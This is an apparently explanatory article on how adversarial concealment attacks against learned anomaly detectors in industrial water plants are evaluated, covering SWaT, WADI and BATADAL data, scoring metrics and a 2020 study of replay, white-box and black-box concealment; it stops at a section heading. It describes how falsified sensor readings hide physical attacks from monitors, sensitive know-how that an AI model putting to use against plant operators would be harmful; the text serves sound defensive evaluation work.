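# Evaluating adversarial attacks on learned anomaly detectors in cyber-physical systems

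## What learned detectors in industrial plants do, and what an attack on them tries to achieve

A cyber-physical system is a set of computers and networks that measure and control a physical process, such as a water treatment plant or an electricity grid. A fault or an attack in such a system usually leaves traces in the physical process, so engineers monitor levels, flows, pressures, and the states of valves and pumps, as well as network traffic. A learned detector automates this monitoring with a machine-learning model, trained mostly on data from normal operation, that raises an alarm when new data do not fit. Researchers test such detectors on data deliberately altered to mislead them, and much of this testing uses three public datasets from water systems.

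### One tank and its control system

In a simple example, a valve lets water into a tank and a pump empties it. A level meter in the tank and a flow meter on the inlet pipe are sensors, which turn physical quantities into electronic values. The valve and the pump are actuators, which turn electronic signals into physical action. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the level, opens the valve when the water falls to a low mark and closes it at a high mark. This is a closed loop, as NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), because the output of the process feeds back into its control and keeps the process near the desired state.

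A real plant has many such loops and several PLCs. Their readings go to a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, where operators see the whole process and can issue commands. A data archive, the historian, stores the readings with their times. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows three consecutive seconds from the historian of a real test plant. The inlet valve is open, one pump is running, and the level rises from 523.867 to 524.221 millimetres. The archive is a table with one row per time step and one column per signal, and a learned detector works on this table.

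Suppose the valve stays open past the high mark and the tank overflows. The overflow is the physical anomaly, which the detector should report. If the level reading is accurate, a simple limit on the level will catch it. If someone has falsified the reading so that it stays flat, each value looks ordinary on its own, but the combination is odd because water is flowing in and the level isn't changing. Taormina, Galelli and colleagues (2018), in *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms*, call such cases contextual anomalies and give the example of large volumes of water leaving the tanks at night, when demand is low. Much of the appeal of learned detectors is that they can catch these cases by modeling all signals jointly, without an engineer having to write down the physics.

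### How the two main detectors reach an alarm

Both common designs use the residual, which is the difference between each measured value and a value that a neural network supplies. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) demonstrates both designs on a water treatment testbed, one scoring anomalies by reconstruction error and the other by prediction error.

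A reconstruction detector usually contains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, describe the version that they attacked. Its input is a short stretch of recent readings from all *n* signals, and its output is a reconstruction of the current reading of each signal. Training on normal data adjusts the network until the reconstructions come close to the measurements. In operation the detector takes the measured values *r* and the reconstructed values *v* and computes the mean squared residual at time *t*:

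$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_{i,t}-v_{i,t})^2$$

It then averages this error over a window of the last few time steps and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. Its designers set θ at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data, so the rule needs no examples of attacks. Before averaging, half a per cent of the training steps exceed θ, which would be 432 steps a day at one reading per second. The window matters because averaging smooths out lone spikes but preserves lasting deviations. Erba and colleagues used a window of 60 seconds for data recorded every second and three readings for data recorded every 15 minutes.

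When the error is averaged over 82 signals, each squared residual has a weight of only 1/82, so a badly wrong tank level can go undetected if the other 81 signals are reconstructed well.

A prediction detector treats each sensor separately and accumulates its residuals over time. The network, often a recurrent one with a memory of earlier inputs (LSTM, for long short-term memory), reads the past several steps and forecasts the next. Jia and colleagues used such a network and passed the residuals to a CUSUM, a running sum with a small allowance per step. Let *d* be the predicted minus the measured value of one sensor and *c* the allowance. The detector keeps one sum for deviations in each direction:

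$$H_t = \max(0,\; H_{t-1} + d_t - c)$$

$$L_t = \min(0,\; L_{t-1} + d_t + c)$$

The detector raises an alarm when *H* rises above an upper limit or *L* falls below a lower one. Suppose the reported tank level is 2 millimetres below the forecast every second, the allowance is 0.5 and the upper limit is 20. The deviation in any single second could pass for noise, but the sum grows by 1.5 per second and crosses the limit in the fourteenth second. Deviations smaller than the allowance never add up, because taking the maximum with zero keeps returning the sum to zero.

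Jia and colleagues set *c* at 0.05 times the standard deviation of the data. To set the limits, they compared each sensor's CUSUM with the attack labels and took the lowest peak that marked an attack. An operator whose plant has no recorded attacks could not tune a detector this way. Because the labelled recordings also served as test data, this choice probably inflates the detector's score on unaltered data, which is the baseline for measuring any later fall.

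Many plants also run a rule checker, which tests fixed relations between sensors and actuators that should always hold. For the tank, one rule might require the inlet valve to be open within twelve seconds of the level reaching the low mark. Jia and colleagues used a set of 23 such rules that Adepu and Mathur had derived earlier for the test plant. A rule checker does not use learning or residuals, so altered data that get past the neural network may still break a rule, especially if they report a pump or valve in an impossible state.

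### Hiding an anomaly, causing false alarms, corrupting the training

The aim that matters most for safety is to hide a real physical anomaly. The attacker disturbs the process, for instance by making a tank overflow, and separately alters the reported data so that the disturbance looks normal to the detector. Only altering the data counts as the concealment attack. Its oldest form is replay, in which the attacker reports values recorded earlier during normal operation. Erba and colleagues study only the concealment, using existing datasets in which the process is already disturbed.

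An attacker may also want the opposite, an alarm while the plant runs normally. Enough false alarms will make operators distrust the detector, and a single well-timed one may lead them to intervene harmfully. NIST's guide lists both uses of false information among the incidents a plant may face: it can disguise unauthorised changes or lead operators to take inappropriate action.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker changes the data from which the detector learns, so that the finished model represents normal operation incorrectly. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) uses the stage of the attack to separate poisoning, which interferes with training, from evasion, which modifies the data that a finished model receives.

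The term "evasion" covers both hiding an anomaly and causing a false alarm, which is one reason papers tend to merge them. Jia and colleagues treat them as two cases of one problem. They alter the data to increase the residual when the plant is normal and to decrease it when the plant is under attack, and they report scores over the whole recording. A plant operator cannot tell from a fall in such a score whether the detector missed real attacks or raised false alarms.

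The two studies also differ in where the altered data go. Erba and colleagues assume that the changes affect only what the PLCs report to the supervisory system, so the control logic keeps working with true readings. In Jia and colleagues' setting, the altered values also pass through the PLCs, so a large change could alter the plant's behaviour. After each alteration, they therefore recomputed which time steps should count as anomalous.

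### What the attacker knows, reads and alters

A white-box attacker knows the detector's model and threshold and can work out whether a given set of readings will raise an alarm. NIST defends studying such attackers, though they may be unrealistic, because they show how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but definitions differ on whether it may query the model. NIST's definition allows the attacker to send queries and observe the answers, while Erba and colleagues rule queries out because each one could set off the alarm the attacker wants to avoid. Their black-box attacker knows only that the plant uses some detector based on deep learning. Jia and colleagues combine white-box and black-box access. Their attacker has full knowledge of the neural network but sees only whether data pass or fail the rule checker. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge,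 such as the type of network but not its trained parameters.

An attacker's access to the plant's signals is separate from their knowledge of the detector. Reading a sensor means observing its values, and altering it means replacing the values that others receive. Erba and colleagues define three levels of access. An unconstrained attacker can read and alter every signal. A partially constrained attacker can read every signal but alter only some of them, and a fully constrained attacker can read and alter only that subset. These differences matter because the signals depend on one another. For example, an attacker who cannot read the inflow has to guess which tank level would agree with it. Erba and colleagues also define a restriction on how much normal data the attacker could record beforehand.

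### Counting right and wrong alarms

At each time step a detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the plant is either in an anomalous state or a normal one. This gives four counts: true positives (TP, anomalous steps with an alarm), false negatives (FN, anomalous steps without one), false positives (FP, normal steps with an alarm) and true negatives (TN, normal steps without one). The usual measures all derive from them:

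- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalous steps that the detector flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal steps that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are justified.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a mean of the two that stays low if either is low.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all steps.

The table uses an invented recording of 1,000 steps, 100 of them anomalous, to show how differently these measures change. In the first row, the detector runs on unaltered data. In the second, an attacker hides most of the anomaly. In the third, an attacker causes false alarms and hides nothing.

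| Case | TP | FP | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 60 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Anomaly hidden | 10 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| False alarms caused | 60 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

Concealment removes five sixths of the correct detections, but accuracy falls only from 0.95 to 0.90 because most of the steps it counts are the 900 normal ones. The false alarms lower accuracy to 0.66, even though the detector still detects the real anomaly as well as before. Recall is therefore the measure to use for concealment, together with the false-positive rate, because a detector that raises an alarm at every step has perfect recall.

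On data from the WADI test plant, the detector that Erba and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 0.97, a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.68 before any concealment. These figures imply that about 6 per cent of the time steps were anomalous, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of about 0.94. On the simulated BATADAL network, the precision was 0.90 and the recall 0.60. F1 is 0.72 in both cases, although a larger share of the alarms were false on WADI and a larger share of the anomalous steps were missed on BATADAL. All these measures count time steps, and counting whole episodes instead can change how a detector is judged.

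### Measuring the size of a change

Perturbation size is how far the altered data differ from the original, and researchers usually express it as a norm. For example, three sensors with readings scaled from 0 to 1 might have original values of (0.50, 0.20, 0.70) and altered values of (0.53, 0.20, 0.66). The differences are then (0.03, 0, −0.04).

The L0 norm counts the sensors that changed, here 2. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of 0.03² + 0.04², or 0.05. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.04. If the attacker had instead changed only the first sensor's reading, by 0.05, L0 would fall to 1, L2 would stay at 0.05 and L∞ would rise to 0.05. Which alteration is smaller depends on the norm. It also depends on how the readings are scaled, because in raw units a level in millimetres would outweigh a flow in cubic metres per hour.

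The two studies restrict different norms. Erba and colleagues limit L0, so the attacker may alter at most *k* of the *n* signals, each by any amount within its normal range. Jia and colleagues let the attacker alter every sensor at once, but only by up to 1 or 10 per cent each. This is an L∞ limit, except for pumps and valves, which can only switch from one state to another. None of the three norms measures whether the altered readings are still physically consistent with one another.

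### The SWaT, WADI and BATADAL datasets

Two of the datasets come from real, scaled-down plants at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), and the third comes from a simulation.

| Dataset | Origin | Signals | Sampling interval | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, December 2015 | Six-stage water treatment testbed | 51 | 1 second | 36 or 41, depending on the source |
| WADI, October 2017 | Water distribution testbed | 123 | 1 second | 15 |
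| BATADAL, 2016–2017 | Simulated town network | 43 | 1 hour | 14 |

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) purifies about 19 litres of water a minute. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, ran it continuously for eleven days, starting from empty tanks. On the last four days they launched attacks lasting from a few minutes to an hour. They collected 946,722 samples and count 36 attacks, but SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page gives 41 for the same recording. The division into seven normal and four attacked days is approximate. Jia and colleagues report 496,800 normal records and 449,909 from the attack period, which is 5.75 and 5.2 days at one record per second. SUTD offers two versions of the normal data, and the later one omits the first 30 minutes, when operators were draining a tank.

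For WADI (Water Distribution), SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page describes 14 days of normal operation and two days with attacks. In 2019 SUTD issued a second version that leaves out the periods when the plant was unstable. Signal counts vary more for this plant than for any other. Erba and colleagues count 103 sensors but use 82, because they exclude the process that returns water for recycling. Jia and colleagues start from 127 sensors and actuators and keep 121, though at one point they write 21. They also give 172,800 records for the 14 normal days, but at one reading per second that number covers only two days. A result "on WADI" can therefore refer to 82 signals or to 121, and an attack that changes four sensors alters a larger share of the signals when there are 82. The number of dataset versions will keep growing. SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* lists twelve SWaT releases,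 the latest from March 2026.

BATADAL is named after the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms, a 2017 competition among seven teams. Taormina and colleagues simulated C-Town, a network modelled on a real medium-sized one, with seven tanks, eleven pumps and nine PLCs. One year of data contains no attacks, a set of about six months contains seven, and a three-month test set contains seven more. The simulation ran in 15-minute steps, but the teams received hourly readings. Several of the attacks already include concealment, either by replay or by an offset added to the readings. Erba and colleagues wanted to add their own concealment, so they simulated the attacks again without the original concealment and kept the 15-minute readings. Scores on their version can't be compared with scores on the original.

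Recent results on the original version suggest how much even this simple concealment achieves. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, ran six detectors trained on normal data on the test set. An autoencoder reached a precision of 0.88 but a recall of only 0.33, and an LSTM predictor reached a recall of 0.19. Nearly every detector flagged two unconcealed attacks from beginning to end, but on four concealed ones none of the six kept its alarm on for more than 36 per cent of the time. The two unconcealed attacks also switched on a reserve pump, which is easy to notice anyway, so the difference may not be due to concealment alone. Still, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Most of the variation in a water network comes from daily demand and the switching of pumps, and a replayed or moderately shifted reading stays within that variation and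 leaves a small residual. Their own detector consists of physical relations, such as the pressure rise across a pump at a given flow, which a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote and checked against normal data. It kept its alarm on for 82 to 99 per cent of each of the four concealed attacks. However, the organisers designed those attacks almost a decade earlier, so they could not have fitted the concealment to these relations.

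## How detection is scored, and how the score can change the verdict on an attack

Researchers score detection by the share of an attack's time steps that the detector flags, by the number of attack episodes it detects, or by how soon it raises the first alarm. An episode is a continuous attack period that spans many time steps. With the same data and detector, a concealment attack can look almost completely successful on one measure and half failed on another.

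### Time steps and episodes

An invented recording shows how far the counts can differ. It lasts 1,000 seconds at one reading per second and contains two 100-second episodes in which a tank overflows. The detector raises 8 false alarms in the 800 normal seconds. Without concealment, its alarm comes on 30 seconds into each episode and stays on to the end, so it flags 70 seconds of each. With concealment, the alarm comes on 30 seconds into the first episode but lasts only 10 seconds, and it stays off throughout the second.

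When detection is scored by time step, recall falls from 0.70 (140/200) to 0.05 (10/200), and F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.09. Accuracy falls less, from 0.932 to 0.802, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.800. The false-positive rate stays at 0.01 (8/800) because the attacker altered only the readings from the two episodes.

When detection is scored by time step, a detector does well if its alarm lasts as long as the anomaly, so long episodes dominate the score. If one attack lasts an hour and another a minute, missing the short one lowers recall by less than 2 per cent. Scoring by episode gives both attacks the same weight. An episode counts as detected if the detector flags any part of it, so missing the short attack lowers episode recall from 1 to 0.5.

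A good practical argument for counting this way is that an operator who gets an alarm half a minute into an overflow can go and look at the tank, and the rest of the alarm adds little. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) likewise justifies lenient scoring on the grounds that one alert anywhere in an episode may be enough for a timely reaction. On this view, the concealment failed in the first episode, even though it removed six sevenths of the alarm.

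Imprecise labels are another reason to score detectors leniently. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, plotted stretches of the SWaT test data so that similar ones lay close together. Some stretches labelled as attacks lay nearer to normal operation than to the other attacks. The labels cover a whole attack period even where the disturbance comes and goes, so a detector that raises no alarm in the gaps loses recall even though there was nothing to detect.

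However, a single short alarm helps only if the operator can tell it from false alarms. Ten seconds of continuous alarm would stand out from eight isolated false alarms, but not from eight consecutive ones.

### Full credit for a single hit

Point adjustment applies the one-alarm argument to time-step scores. If the detector flags at least one step of an episode, the researcher counts every step of that episode as flagged before computing precision, recall and F1. False alarms outside the episodes are unchanged. Xu and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 for monitoring web applications, and it later became common in work on SWaT and WADI.

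In the example, point adjustment raises F1 from 0.80 to 0.98 without concealment and from 0.09 to 0.65 with it. With concealment, the detector flags ten seconds of the first episode, but point adjustment counts 100 as detected. Precision therefore rises from 10/18 to 100/108, although the number of false alarms stays the same.

The trouble is that random alarms benefit even more. Take a program that ignores the readings and flags each second with a probability of 5 per cent. Its chance of hitting an episode of *L* seconds at least once is

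$$1-(1-p)^L = 1-0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

On average it flags 10 anomalous seconds and 40 normal ones. Its F1 is 0.08 when scored by time step, about the same as the real detector's under concealment. With point adjustment, its F1 is almost always about 0.91, well above the real detector's 0.65. A high adjusted score after an attack is therefore not evidence that the detector still works.

Kim and colleagues ran this test on the real datasets. They drew a random anomaly score for every time step, repeated the experiment with five seeds and compared the results with those of seven detectors. On SWaT the random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969, while the best detector, a graph-based network called GDN, reached 0.935. On WADI the figures were 0.965 and 0.855. Without adjustment, the F1 of the random scores fell to 0.216 on SWaT and 0.109 on WADI. A permanent alarm would get almost exactly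 the same F1. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share γ of anomalous steps, so its F1 is 2γ/(1+γ). This gives 0.22 for SWaT, where 12.33 per cent of steps are anomalous, and 0.11 for WADI, where 5.77 per cent are.

The inflation depends on episode length. On a set of server recordings whose episodes averaged 90 steps, random scores reached 0.804, and several detectors did better. SWaT episodes are much longer, and Kim and colleagues' counts imply an average of more than 20 minutes, or over 1,200 readings. A program that flagged one second in 200 at random would flag at least one reading in an episode of that length more than 99 per cent of the time.

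To test the benchmarks themselves, Kim and colleagues also scored an untrained network with random weights, without point adjustment. It reached an F1 of 0.789 on SWaT, where only two of the seven trained detectors did better, with 0.791 and 0.81. On WADI it reached 0.331, and only GDN beat it. An untrained network outputs values close to zero, so its residual is about as large as the reading itself, and many of the labelled anomalies are sudden jumps that stand out without any learning. Concealment that only brings such a jump back into range would lower the score of almost any detector, so the drop alone can't show a weakness in what the model has learned.

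Later comparisons show that a detector can have a high adjusted F1 and still score very low on other measures. In *PATE* (2024), a detector on the server data has an adjusted F1 of 0.91 but only 0.06 on a measure that gives credit according to how close an alarm is to the labelled anomaly. *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares ten detectors on SWaT data in ten-second steps. A network called MtsCID and a simple nearest-neighbour method had nearly the same adjusted F1, 0.842 and 0.846, but their unadjusted scores were 0.014 and 0.783. Judging by its precision and recall, MtsCID correctly flagged about 40 of some 5,460 anomalous steps, and point adjustment raised that count to about 4,000.

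### Measures that combine hits, coverage and delay

Several measures still allow one alarm to count as a detection but give less credit for chance hits. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score for cases where one warning per anomaly is enough. This score combines episode recall with precision by time step, so one alarm earns full credit for detecting an episode, but false alarms still lower the score. In the example, the composite score falls from 0.97 to 0.53, and the random program gets 0.33.

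Kim and colleagues instead proposed a variant, PA%K, which credits the whole episode only if the detector has flagged more than K per cent of it. With K at 20, the example scores 0.98 without concealment, because the detector flagged 70 per cent of the episode, and 0.09 with concealment. The verdict depends on K, since any value below 10 would restore the score with concealment to 0.65. Kim and colleagues therefore also suggest averaging the result over all values of K, which gave 0.88 for a trained network on SWaT and 0.41 for random anomaly scores.

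Neither measure accounts for delay. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) sets a deadline, counting an episode as detected only if an alarm comes within the episode's first *k* steps. In the example, a 60-second deadline would leave the results unchanged, but a 20-second deadline would reduce the detector's score to zero even without an attacker. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) instead gives credit that shrinks as the delay grows.

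Range-based measures score each episode between 0 and 1. Range-based recall has an existence part, which is 1 if the detector flagged any of the episode, and an overlap part, which measures how much it flagged. Researchers can weight the overlap to favour early alarms and reduce it if the alarm is fragmented. With equal weight on existence and overlap, and neither adjustment, each unconcealed episode in the example gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Under concealment the first gets 0.55 and the second 0, an average of 0.28. Full weight on existence gives episode recall, and full weight on overlap gives time-step recall here because the episodes are equally long. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes a related pair, time-aware precision and recall, in which a hit counts only above a minimum overlap. If that minimum were half the episode, concealment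 would reduce the detection part of time-aware recall from 1 to 0 in the example.

The BATADAL competition scored delay explicitly. Taormina and colleagues define the time to detection (TTD) of an attack as the delay until the first alarm, or the full length Δ*t* of the attack if no alarm comes. They average the delays over the *n* attacks and combine the result with a classification score:

$$S_{TTD}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{TTD_i}{\Delta t_i}$$

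$$S_{CLF}=\frac{\text{recall}+(1-\text{false-positive rate})}{2}$$

$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\,S_{TTD}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,S_{CLF}$$

Without concealment, each delay in the example is 30 per cent of its episode, so the timing score is 0.70, the classification score 0.845 and the total 0.77. With concealment, the timing score is 0.35, the classification score 0.52 and the total 0.44. If the remaining ten seconds of alarm had come at the end of the first episode, the total would have been 0.29, although recall by time step and by episode would have stayed the same.

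The table compares the measures. The last column is for the random program with its average numbers of alarms, assuming it hits both episodes.

| Score | No concealment | With concealment | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall by time step | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| F1 by time step | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Episode recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 with point adjustment | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
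| F1 with PA%K, K = 20 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Composite F-score | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Range-based recall, equal weights | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| BATADAL score | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

The random program gets a high BATADAL score because its first alarm comes after 19 seconds on average, sooner than the real detector's. The score also deliberately favours raising alarms. A detector that is always silent gets 0.25 and one that always sounds the alarm gets 0.75, because Taormina and colleagues considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. These two values are the baselines for judging any other result. When Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues ran six detectors on the competition's test set, four scored below 0.75.

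Their autoencoder scored 0.776, just above that value, even though its F1 was only 0.478. Its recall was 0.33 and its false-positive rate works out at about 1 per cent, so its timing score must have been about 0.89. This means the first alarm came, on average, about a ninth of the way through the attack. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues observed the same pattern in most of their baseline detectors, which detected the start of an attack but stopped detecting it once the concealment took effect. Operators who act on the first alarm would have been warned of most attacks, but those who wait to see whether an alarm lasts might have dismissed them.

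### Fixing the threshold before the attack

All these scores require a threshold, which many researchers choose after the fact by trying a range of values on the labelled test data and reporting the one with the best F1. Kim and colleagues did so in their comparison, although they note that the results depend heavily on the choice of threshold. An operator who has no recorded attacks cannot set a threshold this way, nor can they set CUSUM limits as Jia and colleagues did.

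In an attack test, searching for the threshold again on the altered data can hide the effect of the attack. As concealment shrinks the residuals, the search lowers the threshold. In the worst case it picks a threshold that keeps the alarm on permanently, so the reported F1 can never fall below 2γ/(1+γ). In the example that minimum is 0.33, whereas the detector with its original threshold drops to 0.09. If researchers search only on the unaltered data and then keep that threshold, the fall may look larger than it would be in a plant, because the starting score is higher than any operator could achieve.

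A threshold set on normal data alone avoids both errors. The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked had such a threshold. Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the time steps in attack-free data exceeded it. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues likewise used an upper quantile of the scores on normal data and applied the same rule to every learned detector. A paper also has to state its threshold. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) retested one published detector with a threshold taken from a graph because the original paper didn't state it.

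Selecting the best of several runs distorts results in the same way. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, used twelve measures on 250 recordings to compare detectors with no skill, such as random scores and evenly spaced spikes, with the best of six real detectors. With a single run, the no-skill detectors rarely scored close to the best real one on any replacement for point adjustment. On the weakest replacement, the affiliation score, which gives credit for alarms near an episode, a random detector came within 10 per cent of the best real one on 11 per cent of the recordings. This rose to at least a quarter of the recordings with the best of three runs, and to 98 per cent with the best of 41. Even then, the figure stayed at or below 14 per cent for PA%K and most of the measures that use precision and recall. These results won't carry over exactly to water plants, because none of Lyu's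 data come from them and only 0.34 per cent of a typical recording is anomalous, compared with 12 per cent of SWaT. Readers of attack papers likewise need to know how many runs there were if a concealment method starts from random values and the paper reports only its most successful run.

One remedy is to correct the score for chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) subtracts the score expected from a random detector and rescales the result so that a perfect detector still gets 1. If the 5 per cent program serves as the random detector, the adjusted F1 in the example becomes 0.78 without concealment and negative with concealment.

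### False alarms, and attacks that the detector missed anyway

If an attack made the altered readings look exactly like normal ones, the detector would still flag them as often as it flags normal data. Recall would therefore fall to the false-positive rate, not to zero. In the example, that rate is 0.01, so the detector would flag 2 of the 200 anomalous seconds. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.30 would keep a recall of 0.30 under the same attack and look robust. This is why a recall figure after an attack means little without the false-positive rate.

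Chance hits distort episode recall more. At a false-positive rate of 0.01, scattered false alarms would have a 0.63 probability of hitting a perfectly concealed 100-second episode. An episode recall of 0.5, as in the example, could therefore come from false alarms alone. Real false alarms tend to cluster, which makes chance hits rarer, but measuring how much rarer requires counting them on equally long stretches of normal data.

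Detection delays can also be checked against false alarms. Kreso and colleagues timed three detectors on one SWaT attack and report 43.5 seconds for their own, 88 for a transformer network and 112.5 for an autoencoder. The published precision and recall imply false-positive rates of about 1.4 and 1.5 per cent for the two slower detectors. Scattered alarms at those rates would produce a hit after about 70 seconds on average, even if the detector did not respond to the attack.

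Where a paper leaves the false-positive rate out, a reader can recover it from the recall *R*, the precision *P* and the share γ of anomalous steps:

$$\text{false-positive rate}=R\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

For Kreso and colleagues' own detector, this gives about 1.1 per cent on SWaT and 0.8 per cent on WADI, close to the 1 per cent they aimed for. *No Need to Know Physics* reports false-positive rates directly. One detector has a recall of 0.63 and a false-positive rate of 0.09 on a SWaT level sensor. Another, on BATADAL, has an accuracy of 0.93 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 but misses more than half of the anomalous steps.

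An attack's success rate should also exclude anomalies that the detector would have missed anyway. In the example, the detector catches 140 of the 200 anomalous seconds without concealment and 10 with it, so the attack hid 130 of 140, or 93 per cent. Counting all 190 unflagged seconds as successes would give 95 per cent, but the detector had already missed 60 of them. The difference is small here because the detector was fairly good. In the 2020 study by Erba and colleagues, recall on BATADAL was 0.60 before the attack, so 40 per cent of the anomalous steps would count as hidden before the attacker did anything.

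The error can be larger when episodes are counted. If the recording had a third overflow that the detector missed even without concealment, two of three episodes would go undetected under concealment, but the attack would have hidden only one of the two that it could have hidden. In tests by Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues, one detector, an isolation forest, flagged no part of an unconcealed BATADAL attack that switched on a reserve pump. Any concealment attack on that episode would count as a success against this detector. A sound count therefore excludes the episodes that the detector misses when it is run on the unconcealed attacks.

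### Scores in detector papers of 2025 and 2026

Newer detector papers rely less on point adjustment alone, but there is still no common score. In *Rethinking Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection*, Malarkkan, Bai and colleagues (2025) compare detectors on SWaT and WADI by F1 alone and don't explain how they counted detections. Their F1 scores for three older networks are within 0.02 of the unadjusted scores in Kim and colleagues' table, so they probably didn't use point adjustment for those. Lee and colleagues report unadjusted F1, point-adjusted F1 and eTaF1, an enhanced version of the time-aware measures.

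| Paper | Data | Scores | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malarkkan and colleagues | SWaT, WADI | F1 | Not stated |
| Kreso and colleagues | SWaT, WADI | Precision, recall, F1; delay for one attack | From normal data, 1 per cent false alarms |
| Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues | BATADAL | Precision, recall, F1, average precision, BATADAL score | From normal data |
| Lee and colleagues | SWaT, WADI, HAI (a third industrial testbed) | Precision, recall and F1 in three versions | Best eTaF1 on the test data, at most 0.2 per cent false alarms |

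Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on which one is chosen. None of the main result tables in the four papers has a column for the false-positive rate, although two of the papers cap that rate in advance.

The choice of score can also change which detector ranks first. On SWaT, Lee and colleagues' detector leads TSMixer on unadjusted F1, 0.873 to 0.784. With point adjustment, TSMixer is slightly ahead, 0.945 to 0.943. On eTaF1 the gap is wide again, 0.715 to 0.588. An attack that shortened alarms without suppressing them would lower unadjusted F1 and eTaF1 but leave point-adjusted F1 almost unchanged.

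Researchers in this field have long scored detectors inconsistently. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection published up to 2021. The papers used 1.3 datasets on average, the most common measures were ambiguous, and few researchers had adopted newer measures.

USAD, a detector built from two autoencoders, appears in four of these comparisons. Its unadjusted F1 on SWaT varies little, from 0.79 in Kim and colleagues and in Malarkkan and colleagues to 0.80 in Kreso and colleagues and 0.82 in Lee and colleagues. On WADI, its scores in the same four papers are, in the same order, 0.23, 0.25, 0.54 and 0.41. Differences in how the papers prepare the data and choose the threshold can alone more than double the score. If researchers took 0.54 from one paper as their baseline and measured 0.23 in their own set-up after an attack, the attack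 might have had no effect.

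## Hiding anomalies by altering some of the sensors: the 2020 water-network study

An attacker who takes over a plant's supervisory system can falsify every signal, but one who breaks into a single pumping station can falsify only the signals that pass through it. In 2020 Erba and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controls only a few signals can hide a physical anomaly from a learned detector. They say no earlier study had varied the number of sensors the attacker could alter in such a test.

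Their main target was the autoencoder detector with a threshold on the mean squared residual. They ran it on 14 simulated attacks on the BATADAL network and 15 real ones on the WADI testbed. Its false-positive rate was 0.01 on both.

The researchers compared three ways of concealing anomalies. In the replay attack, the attacker substitutes readings from the same time of day a few days earlier, which requires no knowledge of the detector. In the white-box attack, the attacker repeatedly changes readings within their normal range until the average residual drops below the threshold or the number of attempts reaches a limit. In the black-box attack, the attacker trains a separate autoencoder on recorded normal data and reports its output in place of the anomalous readings. This relies on the autoencoder and the detector having learned similar patterns of normal behavior from the same plant.

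### Recall when every signal is alterable

| Dataset | No concealment | Replay | White-box search | Black-box learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Replay did at least as well as the other two methods on both datasets, although it needs the least knowledge and no computation. A full replay consists of real normal data, so recall should fall to roughly the false-positive rate of 0.01. Recall of 0 on BATADAL fits this, but recall on WADI was higher, at 0.07, perhaps because some of the replayed data was itself unusual.

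The white-box search left the detector with a recall of 0.14 on BATADAL, so it did worse than replay even though the attacker knew everything about the detector. Readings that hide the remaining steps must exist, because the replayed readings hid them. The search failed to find them within its limit on attempts, and Erba and colleagues note that their alterations are not necessarily optimal. Their recall figures therefore apply only to these attack methods, and a better method could lower them.

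The learned model performed as well as the search on BATADAL. On WADI, however, it removed a little over half of the correct detections, while the search removed 90 per cent.

### Recall when only some signals are alterable

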